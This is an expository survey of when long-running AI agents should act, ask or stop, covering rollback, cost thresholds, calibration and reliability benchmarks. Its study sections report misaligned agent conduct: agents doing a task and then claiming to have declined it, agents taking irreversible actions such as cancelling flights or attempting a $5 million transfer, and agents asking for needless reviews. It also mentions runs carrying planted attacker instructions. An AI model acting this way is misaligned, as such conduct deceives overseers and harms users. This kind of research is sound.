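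*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory and control in long-running agents, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. Rollback is needed mostly for effects on the outside world, such as payments and deletions, and even fewer works tried to undo these.

Zhai and colleagues tested a way for an AI system to undo its work when a user changes her mind halfway through a task. Their method finds the earliest costly or irreversible step that conflicts with the new request, compensates for the steps after it where it can, and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, it matched the quality of starting from scratch, which wasted 14.6 times as many completed steps. The tools were simulated and correctly labelled for reversibility, but real tools often lack such labels. The paper also lists creating a file as exactly reversible by deleting it, which is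 no longer true once someone else has written in the file.

One argument is that the available tools limit which actions an agent can undo, however well it plans. For example, even a better model can't unsend an email. The proposed remedy is to change the tools, such as by adding a cancellation function or moving the irreversible steps later.

Waghmare and Sufi tested whether saving a copy before each edit would let an agent work with fewer interruptions. They replayed recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted how many times their software would have required a person's approval. In 1,209 harmless runs, simulated copies reduced that count from 1,904 to 1,903. Only 15 of 59 recorded additions to files met the conditions for a safe restore. Fourteen of those 15 came from runs in which an attacker had planted instructions for the agent, so in this sample saving copies removed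 far more approval checks from attacked runs than from harmless ones.

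## When to act, ask or stop

An agent that is about to delete a customer's account can go ahead, ask a person to review the deletion first, or stop. Asking and stopping both count as abstaining. Reviewers cost money and customers want their requests handled, so an agent that asks about everything isn't much use. How sure an agent should be before acting alone depends mostly on how much harm a mistake would do.

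### A rule for one action

The comparison uses five numbers:

- p is the probability that this particular action is wrong, given the information available just before the agent acts. This is the action-level uncertainty.
- B is the benefit if the action is right.
- L is the loss if the action is wrong.
- c is the cost of a review.
- r is the share of errors that the reviewer catches.

Suppose for now that the reviewer approves every correct action, that an error caught in time does no harm, and that stopping neither gains nor loses anything. On average, the three options are then worth:

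act: (1 − p)B − pL

ask: (1 − p)B − p(1 − r)L − c

stop: 0

Acting and asking bring the same benefit, so B drops out when we compare them. A review prevents an expected loss of prL and costs c. Asking therefore beats acting alone when

p > c/(rL)

Stopping is better than asking when the expected benefit, (1 − p)B, is less than the expected loss from errors the reviewer misses, p(1 − r)L, plus the burden of the review, c. This happens when the probability of error, p, is greater than (B − c)/(B + (1 − r)L).

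For the support agent, let a review cost $2 and catch 90% of errors, and let a correctly handled request be worth $20 to the company. The thresholds for a change that staff can restore and for a permanent deletion are far apart:

| | Restorable change (L = $50) | Permanent deletion (L = $5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | p below 4.4% | p below 0.044% |
| Ask | p from 4.4% to 72% | p from 0.044% to 3.5% |
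| Stop | p above 72% | p above 3.5% |

The agent's error rate is 0.1% for both restorable changes and deletions. It can make a restorable change without asking, but it should ask before deleting anything.

Reviewing all 200 daily deletions would cost $400 and cut the expected loss from $1,000 to $100, so the company would save $500 a day. Reviewing the other 19,800 actions, where an error costs only $5, would cost $39,600 a day and prevent about $89 of losses.

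Making an action easier to undo lowers L, which raises the error rate at which an agent can act alone. Keeping deleted accounts for 48 hours brought the average cost of a wrong deletion down to $2,030, which puts the threshold at 0.11%, just above the agent's error rate of 0.1%. With the 30-day window, the average cost is about $300 and the threshold is 0.75%, so the company could drop the reviews.

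The 0.1% is an average, and the risk of error may vary a great deal between deletions. Suppose 190 of the day's 200 requests are clear, with a 0.01% chance of error, and ten are ambiguous, with a 1.81% chance. The average is still 0.1%, but the company can review only the ten ambiguous requests, at a cost of $20, and let the agent handle the rest. The day's total cost, including reviews, is then about $206, compared with $500 for reviewing everything and $1,000 for reviewing nothing. The extra saving depends entirely on someone or something being able to identify the ambiguous requests.

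Real reviewers also block some correct actions. If ours blocks 2% of the correct deletions, asking costs another 40 cents in lost benefit and the threshold rises slightly, to 0.053%. Both c and r may also get worse if the agent asks so often that it overloads the reviewer.

An agent can often check an action itself before asking anyone. Looking up the account's last login costs a fraction of a cent. If such lookups caught 60% of wrong deletions, the chance of a wrong deletion, p, would fall from 0.1% to 0.04%, which is below the threshold for asking. PocketOS's agent wrote that it had skipped this kind of check.

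Stopping can do harm, as when a car stops in a motorway lane or an agent stops halfway through moving a customer's records. The car usually has no time to ask a person what to do. If stopping does harm K, its value is −K instead of 0, so the agent should accept a higher probability of error p before it stops.

### Older forms of the rule

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer came from work on reading printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine declines to name the character. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rejection rule and how the error and rejection rates trade off. Under Chow's rule, the machine abstains when the expected loss from its best guess exceeds a fixed loss assigned to rejection, or pL > c in the notation used here. This is the rule for asking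 with r = 1, which assumes that whoever handles the rejected character always reads it correctly.

Medical decisions are a closer parallel, because doctors also have an imperfect check available. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment, and above the "test-treatment" threshold, she should treat without testing. The test is worth its risks only between the two thresholds. They depend on the test's reliability and risks, and on the treatment's benefits and risks. For an agent, withholding treatment corresponds to stopping, testing to asking, and treating to acting.

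Their model also covers a doctor who has no test. She should treat if the probability of disease is above H/(B + H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. By the same rule, the support agent, working at night with no reviewer on duty, should delete if p is below 20/5,020, or about 0.4%. Its p is 0.1%, so deleting is better than refusing the request. The deletion is worth about $15 on average without a review and $17.50 with one, so holding the request until a reviewer arrives in the morning is better than deleting right away if the delay costs less than $2.50.

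A medical test that can't change the doctor's decision has no value, however accurate it is. Similarly, asking a reviewer who approves everything (r = 0) is never worthwhile, whatever the value of p.

Some operators would rather limit errors than set penalties. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compared three ways of stating the problem for a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The designer can set a penalty for each time the classifier abstains, as Chow did. She can cap the average loss on the answers it gives and have it answer as often as the cap allows. Or she can fix how often it must answer and minimise the average loss. They proved that the best strategy has the same form in all three cases: answer when the expected loss on an input is below some threshold, abstain when it is above, and, if necessary, choose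 at random when it equals the threshold.

A cap on the average error rate doesn't limit the risk of each action, though. Suppose the company allows at most 0.05% of executed deletions to be wrong. The agent can carry out the 190 clear ones, which add little to the average, and then four of the ten ambiguous ones, each with a 1.81% chance of error. The average is then 0.047%, which is within the cap, but the four customers affected by the ambiguous deletions each face a risk 36 times the stated limit.

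### The value of waiting

An agent can often wait and learn more before deciding, which the options so far leave out. Suppose an action earns $10 whatever happens but has a 1% chance of also causing a $500 loss. Acting now is worth $10 − 0.01 × $500 = $5 on average. Waiting a day would cost $1 and reveal whether the loss would occur. In 99 cases out of 100 the agent would then act and earn the $10, and in the other it would do nothing, so waiting is worth 0.99 × $10 − $1 = $8.90 on average. An agent that compared only acting now with never acting would act now, and would earn $3.90 less on average than if it had waited.

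Economists studying land use showed in the 1970s that replacing an uncertain future value with its average makes irreversible choices look better than they are. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows how valuable it would be intact. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Using the average, as Fisher later admitted he had done himself, ignores the fact that developers can still build on preserved land next year but nobody can bring back the original forest.

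The correction has a simple formula, which Fisher (1997) restates in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. The value of being able to learn before deciding is

E[max(outcome of acting, 0)] − max(E[outcome of acting], 0)

where E means the average over what might turn out to be true and 0 is the value of not acting. In the example, the first part is 0.99 × $10 = $9.90 and the second is $5. The information is therefore worth $4.90, and it pays to wait as long as the delay costs less than that. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, reached the same condition for firms deciding when to invest.

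This value can't be negative, since anyone who receives the information is free to ignore it. The argument for caution doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so a company that cares only about its average profit should still wait in the example. But it applies only if the decision maker can postpone the action and would learn something by doing so. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing if further information can't resolve the uncertainty.

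An AI agent that delays an action may learn nothing by waiting. As Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value*, Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. But if the support agent holds a doubtful deletion for a day and tells nobody, it knows no more than before. To learn anything, it has to email the customer or hide the account so that she notices. Delayed deletion works well partly because it shows the customer the effect of the action while she can still object. Similarly, an agent that has to move 10,000 files can move ten, check the result and then continue.

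Waiting can also let harm grow. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where acting early may commit money that can't be recovered, and acting late may allow irreversible warming. An agent that finds a stranger emptying a customer's account faces a similar choice, because the thief may finish while the agent takes a day to confirm the theft. Postponed decisions also pile up, leaving less attention for the next day's decisions.

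There is little evidence on how large the value of waiting usually is. The OECD chapter cites Bulte and colleagues (2002), who estimated it for tropical forests in Costa Rica. They found that the value of waiting justified keeping more forest, but mattered considerably less than properly valuing the forest's ordinary benefits. This suggests that an operator should work out L first and refine the timing afterwards.

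### The case for expected cost, and its premises

Everything above picks the option with the best average result. The argument for doing so runs roughly like this:

1. Someone can put all the losses and benefits on one scale.
2. The operator knows p well enough to compare the options.
3. No single loss is large enough to ruin the people who bear it.
4. Over many decisions, the total result then comes close to the sum of the averages, so the option with the best average should leave them best off.

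The first premise looks weak when a loss isn't money. It is hard to put a price on disclosing a customer's address to a violent former partner, for example. Franc and colleagues note that pricing is difficult when the error and the rejection are measured in different physical units, and they offer the cap on average loss as an alternative. Still, any cut-off implies a price. A company that reviews deletions only when p is above 0.1%, at $2 a review and with r = 0.9, behaves as if a wrong deletion cost about $2,200. If its managers think that figure is absurd, the cut-off doesn't match how bad they think a wrong deletion is.

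The estimate of the loss, L, often needn't be exact either. At p = 0.1%, asking before a deletion is worthwhile for any L above $2,200, so the company doesn't have to settle whether a lost account costs $5,000 or $50,000. Deciding whose losses to include in L is harder. An operator that leaves out its customers' losses will get a threshold that favors the operator over them.

Chow's rule can work without exact probabilities because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability lies. If a classifier should answer whenever it is more than 80% sure, it should answer whether the right figure is 88% or 96%. This weakens the objection in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) that the rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in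 practice.

This helps with the restorable change, where the threshold is 4.4% and the error rate 0.1%, because an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 40 without changing the decision. It helps less with deletions, where the agent has to distinguish a 0.04% chance of error from a 0.1% chance. A stated confidence of "99%" is far too coarse for that. The rule therefore requires the most precise estimates for the most dangerous actions, and for those it is safer to review every action of a given type, whatever confidence the agent reports.

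The third premise fails when the support agent spends a day working from a wrong rule. If this happens one day in 1,000, the average loss is unchanged, but the $1 million cost comes all at once, and a firm with $800,000 in reserve doesn't survive it. The firm can't rely on later decisions to average out the loss. And if the agent applied the wrong rule confidently, each deletion will have looked safe when judged alone.

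Expected-cost calculations can include bankruptcy. If the firm is worth $10 million as a going concern, a one-in-1,000 daily chance of losing it has an expected cost of $10,000 a day, not $1,000, and the thresholds tighten accordingly. But the calculation depends on the chance of a wrong-rule day and the full cost of a collapse, and nobody has measured either. The owners may also undercount the cost of a collapse, because limited liability leaves part of it with customers and creditors. Insurance would replace the rare loss with a regular premium, if an insurer were willing to quote one.

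### Caps and precaution

One alternative is to cap the probability of disaster and minimise expected cost only among the options that stay under the cap. A board may find it easier to agree that the chance of losing the company should stay below 1% a year than to agree on what the company is worth. The cap also prevents many small benefits from justifying a chance of ruin above the limit, which minimising expected cost alone would allow.

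A cap treats a probability just below the limit as acceptable and one just above it as forbidden, although the two are almost the same. It also ignores how bad a disaster is once the loss is large enough to count as one, so a loss that closes the firm and one that also harms a million customers count equally against the cap. And the operator still has to estimate a probability, for an event so rare that it has probably never seen one. The agent makes 73,000 deletions a year, so an annual cap of 1%, shared equally among them, allows each deletion about a one in 7.3 million chance of causing a disaster.

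Nobody can check a figure like that from an agent's record. A better way to stay within the cap is to make the disaster smaller, which doesn't require estimating its probability. If the company keeps deleted accounts for 30 days and customers complain at the usual rate, a day of applying the wrong rule costs about $60,000, which the firm in the example survives.

The strict precautionary rule goes further and forbids an irreversible action whenever serious harm is possible, however unlikely. This has some appeal when nobody can estimate p, for instance in the first week of a new kind of agent. But serious harm is nearly always possible, so a support agent that followed the rule would never delete anything. It would refuse even the customer with the violent former partner, though that customer may have good reason to want their records gone that day. When both acting and not acting could be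 disastrous, as in the climate case, the rule forbids both.

Under a milder version, the agent chooses the option whose worst case is least bad, but only when it has no usable probabilities. This rule gives an answer even when every option is dangerous. However, a single far-fetched outcome can determine the choice, and an imaginative person can think of one for any option.

The value of waiting supports a more limited kind of precaution, in which an agent holds off from an irreversible action when delay does little harm and somebody will learn something from it. The OECD chapter argues that this reasoning still applies when the probabilities themselves are unknown, because waiting may reveal them. Once further delay would reveal nothing new, the agent should go back to comparing the downsides of acting and not acting.

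Any of these rules would let the support agent take most of its actions, because the possible losses are small. The rules disagree about the few actions that could ruin the firm or badly hurt a customer. For those actions, the probability is the least reliable input, so it seems wise to rely on limits that don't require one.

### A controller that compares the options

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, built a system that makes this sort of comparison at each step of a task. SURE-Act is a controller, a small language model that runs alongside an agent and chooses what kind of step it takes next. There are up to four choices: ask the user, look something up, make a reversible change, or make an irreversible one. For each, the controller estimates three things and combines them as

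value = chance of success − λ × interaction cost − η × chance of a critical error

A critical error here means an irreversible action that the environment accepts without the required authorisation. The controller picks the step with the highest value, and the agent carries it out.

A controller can't learn this from ordinary logs, which record only what happened after the step the agent took. Liu and colleagues used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for testing agents that use tools. They paused tasks at 1,036 decision points, copied the environment, and tried each permitted step in a separate copy. The same agent then finished the task from there. This gave them 3,115 outcomes, including outcomes of steps the agent would not have chosen.

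The weights λ and η both default to 1, so one critical error cancels out one successful task. For the support agent's deletions, a $20 benefit and a $5,000 loss would imply a weight of 250. Liu and colleagues found no clear difference when they halved and doubled η, but they left most of the range between 1 and 250 untested.

ToolSandbox's main score for a task runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 if the agent makes a critical error. The controller raised the average score on 89 task families not used in its training. The gain was 0.0575 for agents running on the open model Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, 0.0216 with 8 billion and 0.0252 with 14 billion.

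Those averages are less stable than they look. Liu and colleagues got them by repeatedly splitting the same pool of task families, and they caution that this doesn't show how results would vary on new families. When they resampled whole families, the 95% intervals included zero for both the smallest model (−0.006 to 0.130) and the middle one (−0.021 to 0.066). The training data were also unstable. Over three repeats of the labelling, the best step changed at 345 of 725 decision points.

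Although scores rose, critical errors became more common in every evaluation for which Liu and colleagues report a breakdown. They call the gain a "task-competence result and not a safety one". It is perhaps unsurprising that the controller allowed a few more critical errors, since they were weighted no more heavily than failed tasks.

Overruling the agent too often also lowered performance. When the controller stayed on throughout a task, it intervened at 93% of decision points and lowered the score by 0.0707 on the development tasks. Liu and colleagues therefore made the controller return control to the agent permanently once the controller had proposed the same kind of step three times in a row. Interventions fell to 23%, and the score rose by 0.0344. In a separate comparison, a simple schedule that intervened about as often, always with the same kind of step, gained 0.0082. The experiment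 couldn't reliably distinguish the schedule's effect from the controller's, so it isn't clear how much the estimates contribute.

They also compared fixed policies on the recorded decision points. Always making an irreversible change when possible did worst, followed by always asking the user. Always looking something up did nearly as well as the best fixed policy, which is consistent with checking being worthwhile when it takes little effort.

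SURE-Act asked the user a question at only 0.36% of decision points, although about 45% of its shortfall against perfect choices came from points where asking was best. Liu and colleagues also built 24 pairs of cases with a missing fact. In one version of each pair, the agent could look the fact up in its environment, and in the other, only the user knew it. SURE-Act preferred the lookup in all 24 pairs, even in the version where only the user knew the fact.

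## Whether agents can recognise their own errors

The rule for acting, asking or stopping requires an estimate of p, the probability of error, before each action. This estimate usually comes from the model itself or from a second program that monitors the model.

### Sources of an estimate

Token probabilities are the most direct signal that an agent may be wrong. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each token it might write next. If it gave only 60% to the account number it wrote, it came fairly close to writing a different one. Reading these probabilities takes almost no extra computation, but not every provider makes them available. They also reflect wording, not just facts, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" compete for probability although they are the same answer.

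A developer can also ask the model how confident it is. This works with any model and adds about a line of text per step. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), models tend to give high, round numbers, and their stated confidence can shift with what the reader seems to want. The model generates the number as it does any other text, so an agent that has misread a request may also misjudge how well it understood it.

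Another approach is to run the same decision several times and measure how often the results agree. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, and the operator has to collect the proposed actions without carrying them out. Actions are also harder to compare than answers, because two differently written database queries may return the same records, and the same command may have different effects on different days. Agreement is weak evidence that an action is correct when the agent's instructions contain a wrong rule, because every run will probably follow it.

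The last option is a separate risk model, which a developer trains on past runs with known outcomes. Some risk models, called probes, use the language model's internal activity, and others use features of the whole run. A probe takes little enough computation to run at every step, but the developer needs past cases that resemble the new ones and access to the model's internals. Lin and colleagues collected 120 papers and found none that studied whether a probe trained on factual questions can also predict whether an agent's actions are correct.

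They sorted those papers by how each method estimates uncertainty, at what stage of the agent's work it applies, and where the uncertainty comes from. Their five sources call for different responses:

| Source of uncertainty | Example for the support agent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity in the request | A customer with two accounts writes "delete my account" | Ask the customer |
| Missing knowledge | The agent doesn't know the current refund policy | Look it up, or hand the case over |
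| Tools and surroundings | The order system returns an outdated record | Repeat the query or check another source |
| Errors from earlier steps | The agent picked up the wrong customer number at its third action | Replan or roll back |
| Other agents | A second agent, built on the same model, confirms the wrong account | Give their agreement less weight, or bring in an arbiter |

The operator can't tell from a single confidence score of 80% which of these applies. The SURE-Act controller had this problem when it selected a lookup for facts that only the user knew.

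### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's confidence estimates are calibrated if they match its actual success rate, so that 90% of the actions given 90% confidence succeed. They discriminate well if actions that will succeed get higher scores than actions that will fail, and they can have either property without the other.

Suppose three agents each take 1,000 actions, of which 50 are wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 100 of each agent's actions. Agent A reports 95% confidence in every action. It is perfectly calibrated, since 95% of its actions are right. But because every action has the same score, the reviewer has to pick 100 at random and will find about five errors. Agent B reports 99% confidence in 900 actions and 59% in the other 100, and both figures are accurate. The reviewer checks the 100 less certain actions and finds 41 errors. Agent C sorts its actions into the same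 two groups but reports 70% and 20% confidence.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 95% on all 1,000 | 99% on 900, 59% on 100 | 70% on 900, 20% on 100 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Brier score | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.124 |
| Errors among the 100 reviewed | about 5 | 41 | 41 |

Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and success rate, taken over groups of actions with similar confidence. AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better, and poor calibration and poor discrimination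 both raise it.

Agent C is as useful as Agent B for choosing what to review, but its numbers can't be used directly in the cost rule. For a restorable change, where the agent should act alone if p is below 4.4%, Agent B would handle 900 actions without help. Agent C would ask about those 900 and refuse the other 100. With enough past cases, a developer can fix this fairly easily by learning that Agent C's "70%" means 99% and its "20%" means 59%. No such conversion can help Agent A, because it gives every action the same score.

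Good calibration can even hide poor discrimination. In *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe research on choosing between several attempts at one question. Methods whose confidence closely matched average accuracy often struggled to tell the right attempts from the wrong ones. They conclude that a signal that separates the two more clearly is more useful for this task, even if it is overconfident. That is reasonable for choosing between attempts, but an agent deciding whether to delete an account needs an accurate probability that it is right.

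### Why actions are harder to judge than answers

An agent can be well calibrated on each step of a task and still misjudge its chance of completing the whole task. Lin and colleagues show this with an agent whose two steps both depend on one coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so 50% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 25% for the whole task. But the true figure is 50% if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. An agent's steps are often linked, because each one uses the results of those before it.

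Some of the uncertainty also comes from outside the model. If the order system returns an old record, the model's own probabilities will not show that the record is out of date.

It may also take a long time to learn whether an action was right. Test questions have known answers, but a customer may not discover a wrong deletion for months. Until then, the company's records show the deletion as a success, and any calibration based on those records will make the agent look better than it is.

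The warning also has to come while somebody can still do something about it. Zhang and colleagues describe a broader move in research from scoring a finished answer to using uncertainty to steer the model while it works. For agents, Lin and colleagues adopt a measure called intervention advantage:

advantage = expected result if someone intervenes now − expected result if the agent continues

Suppose the support agent is about to make a permanent deletion that has a 2% chance of being wrong. Continuing is worth 0.98 × $20 − 0.02 × $5,000 = −$80.40 on average, so stopping the agent gains about $80. If the agent goes ahead, and an angry email from the customer an hour later raises the probability of an error to 99%, intervening then would gain nothing because nobody can restore the account. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever an error is likely would do so after the email, but not before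 the deletion, when stopping the agent would have helped.

In several small experiments, Lin and colleagues tested the confidence that models state during a task. In one, the 2024 model Qwen2.5-32B searched for the answers to 300 questions in at most six steps, and at each step it estimated the chance that its final answer would be right. At the first step, its estimates were 17 percentage points too low on average. Among the runs that lasted to the sixth step, they were 32 points too high. The overall calibration error of 0.125 did not show this change. Recalibration cut that error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much newer model, answered 72% of the same questions correctly, compared with 66% for Qwen, but its calibration error was 0.248 and it was overconfident at every step.

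A longer test used two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a chore. Over the last ten steps, their forecasts of success exceeded the actual rate by 42 and 83 percentage points respectively. Most runs that last that long are failing, and the models didn't lower their forecasts enough. A rule based only on the step number predicted success better than either model's stated confidence. Llama's AUROC was 0.293, below the chance level of 0.5, which means it tended to be more confident in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded.

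ALFWorld also has a built-in planner that detects when a step takes the agent further from its goal. The first such error came, on average, 35% of the way through a run for Qwen and 20% for Llama. Stated confidence in the mistaken action was 86% for Qwen and 84% for Llama. In about 60% of these runs the agent got back to where it had been, but it went on to complete the task in only 10% of them for Qwen and 8% for Llama. Harder tasks probably cause both early errors and failure, so the error may not have caused the failure. Still, an operator waiting for the agent to express doubt would have let most of these errors through.

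Lin and colleagues emphasise that these results apply only to the models and tasks tested. On the search questions, Gemini's stated confidence did rank its successes above its failures more reliably than the step number, so whether it helps to ask an agent how confident it is seems to vary between deployments.

### Fifteen models, five runs per task

The broadest measurements of agent reliability so far come from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a Princeton University group that tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. OpenAI's models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Anthropic's from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.7, and Google's from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash.

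Rabanser and colleagues tested the models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. They had each model attempt every task five times, and they also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, the agent rated its confidence.

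They took four properties from safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve measures:

| Property | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and consume similar time and money |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, when formats change, and when someone rewords the instructions |
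| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
| Safety | The share of tasks without a rule violation, and how severe the violations are when they happen |

A task's score for consistency of outcome is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the user knows what to expect.

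All the models scored low on consistency. An agent that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, even though the researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output wherever the provider allowed it. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve a task. If a company tries its agent only once on each kind of request before release, a success is weak evidence that the agent will succeed on the next attempt.

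Most models performed well when tools failed or formats changed. They differed much more when instructions were reworded, which is surprising because "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" mean the same thing.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it showed no clear improvement and got worse in some of the newest models. So on GAIA's more open-ended tasks, a newer agent's average confidence is closer to its actual success rate, but operators are no better able to pick out the failed runs. Calibration scores also depend partly on the test. Removing the faulty τ-bench tasks improved calibration for almost every agent, because a wrong answer key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident.

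Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The rules covered unauthorised changes, charge and refund amounts, identity checks and attempts to get round company policy. The most common violation was getting the amount wrong. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, but a few were severe.

Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score, which rose only slightly over the two years. They left safety out of the score and made it a separate condition that an agent has to meet, because rare disasters barely change an average. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still score well.

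The safety score still contains an average. It is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks. But a wrong permanent deletion costs the support agent's company a thousand times as much as a mislabelled ticket, while the scale counts the worst violation as only four times as severe as the mildest.

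The summary score for predictability has a similar weakness. It is 1 minus the Brier score, so Agent A, which gives 95% every time, would score about 0.95 even though its confidence ratings don't help anyone choose what to review. If it were right 60% of the time and always said 60%, it would score 0.76. The score can therefore rise just because a model succeeds more often, so anyone who wants to know whether an agent can flag its own mistakes should look at discrimination separately.

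The limitations that Rabanser and colleagues list include the small number of benchmarks, the use of a single agent design on each, and the reliance on a language model to judge safety. Turning off randomness may also make the agents look more reliable than they are in use. An agent that succeeds on 80% of the 26 airline tasks fails only about five, which is a small sample for measuring discrimination. Perhaps the most important limitation for irreversible actions is that the agents rated their confidence after they had finished, when a refund had already gone out.

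### Acting first and declining afterwards

A more direct test is whether an agent declines to act when it should. *AgentAbstain* uses 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail. The agent should complete one of them, but in the other, a problem such as missing information, contradictory records or a broken tool means it should refuse or ask. It gets credit only if it is right on both. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can't expect more than 25%.

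Seventeen models attempted each task once. They included OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and six open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, getting 59.5% and 59.4% of the pairs right, and GPT-4o came last with 33%. On average, the models did 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but declined only 59.1% of those they should have declined. Only Opus 4.7 did better at declining than at acting. Newer generations of Claude and Gemini were better at declining than older ones, whereas the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families had become better at acting and worse at declining.

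Agents were no more careful when a mistake would change something. They declined correctly in 58.5% of cases where the task involved an action and 61.8% where it was only a request for information. In one task, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

In 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent did the task and then claimed to have declined. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the rate was about one in ten when the task involved an action. In a similar failure, seven models that had to cancel a flight and rebook cancelled it before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which left the traveller with no flight. An operator who read only the final messages might think the agents had shown good judgement.

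More information would not have prevented most of these failures. In the tasks where the warning sign appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the sign had appeared in a tool's result. For an operator, this suggests running a separate check on tool results before any irreversible step, since the agent can't be relied on to use what it has just read.

An automated system wrote the tasks and a language model judged the replies, though three human reviewers rated between 94% and 98% of a sample of tasks as well designed. Agents should decline half of the tasks, a far higher share than a support agent would normally see, so the test results are not error rates for agents in use.

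### Asking when there is no need

Agents can also be too cautious. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude-5-Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on 4,320 puzzles about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching people. In a typical puzzle, a group is choosing an apartment and one person's preference is unknown. The model should choose without asking if the same apartment is best whatever that person prefers, and ask if the choice depends on the answer. If no apartment meets the budget, asking about preferences won't help, so the model should propose relaxing a requirement. A program worked out the right decision for each puzzle.

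Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time, but 303 of its 321 errors were on puzzles where it should simply have acted. These made up half of the puzzles, so Astra intervened unnecessarily in about 14% of them and missed a necessary intervention in under 1% of the others. Most of Claude-5-Sonnet's errors (468 of 551) were also on puzzles where it should simply have acted.

Prompt wording had a large effect. On a further 540 pairs of puzzles, Astra got both decisions right in 76.7% of pairs. When Li and colleagues added explicit instructions about what each kind of reply had to contain, this rose to 98.3% on the same puzzles. The other two models they retested, Claude-5-Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also improved overall. A tendency to ask too much may therefore come partly from the prompt, so operators should test an agent with the exact instructions it will have when deployed.

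The puzzles in the main test required a single reply, with no tools and nothing at stake. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B were also tested in both studies, so the results don't show that newer models have simply become more cautious than those in *AgentAbstain*. Real requests also rarely have a provably correct decision.

If the support agent asked for a needless review about 14% of the time, and each review cost $2, its company would spend $56 a day on needless reviews of deletions and about $5,500 a day on needless reviews of ordinary actions.

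## Statistical limits on harmful actions

A risk score can be useful even if it is badly calibrated. Suppose a risk model scores the support agent's proposed deletions from 0 (looks safe) to 1 (looks dangerous). If the company knows which past deletions were wrong, it can count how many of them had low scores and pick a cut-off. The agent then carries out deletions that score at or below the cut-off and abstains from the rest. Conformal risk control picks the cut-off so that the expected rate of harmful executed actions stays within a risk budget, α, that the operator sets in advance.

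*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The set is larger for harder cases.

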